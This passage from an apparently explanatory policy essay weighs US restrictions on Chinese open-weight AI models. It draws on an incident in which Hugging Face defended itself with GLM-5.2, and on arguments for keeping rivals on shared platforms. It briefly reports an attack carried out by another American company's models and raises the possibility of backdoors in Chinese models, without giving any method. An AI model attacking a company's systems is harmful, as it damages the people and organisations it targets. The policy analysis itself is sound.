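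In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) takes this as a reason not to sort models into good and bad by country. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but points out that a ban on them would have left an American company unable to use the tool that worked during an attack by another American company's models. He wants policymakers to test which models help defenders in practice before restricting any. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded instead that American companies should loosen safeguards that only make them less competitive.

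GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face because it was capable, would handle attack code and was under the company's control. An equally good American open-weight model would have done as well, and so might an online service that gave verified security teams fuller access. The episode therefore supports the case for open weights and better access for defenders more than the case for Chinese models in particular. But such an American model may not have existed in July 2026. The U.S. government's testers judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and the House chairmen, who favour a ban, concede that the country lacks competitive open models. The ability to work with attack code that helped Hugging Face is also useful to criminals, and American officials list it among the dangers.

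No American rule in force in December 2026 would have stopped Hugging Face from using the model it did, because Hugging Face is a private company and DeepSeek didn't make the model. A federal agency would find it harder to do the same under the House chairmen's proposed ban. Exceptions to the existing DHS order need a written request and written approval, which could take too long during an attack that moves as fast as July's. If Congress widens the ban, it could approve in advance emergency use by security teams on isolated computers, where a backdoor could do little harm.

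### Lohn's advice on keeping rivals on shared platforms

Lohn gave similar advice in 2021, before the companies' letter and Fedasiuk's warning, urging the United States to refrain from "aggressions that would drive rival nations off these sharing platforms." He acknowledged the short-term pressure to cut adversaries off from sites such as GitHub, but expected those countries to respond by building their own platforms. He compared this with computer chips, where the United States had lost its dominance in manufacturing and, with it, some of its confidence that it could get chips and trust them.

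The history of Gitee partly supports his argument, because China's industry ministry commissioned it after GitHub had restricted other countries. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of American restrictions, since China already wanted independence from foreign software and later chose to block Hugging Face. American restraint might have slowed the growth of Chinese hubs without preventing it.

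Lohn wanted the United States to stay dominant in both making and distributing shared resources. The country has since lost its lead in making popular open-weight models, but Chinese developers still publish most of their major releases on Hugging Face. This means that an American company, subject to American courts, distributes and scans those files. A ban on federal use would not change this. An order forcing Hugging Face to remove Chinese models would, and people who wanted Qwen, inside or outside the United States, would have to get it from ModelScope or a mirror. They would also lose the easiest way to check that ModelScope's copy is genuine, which is to compare its hash with the one on Hugging Face.
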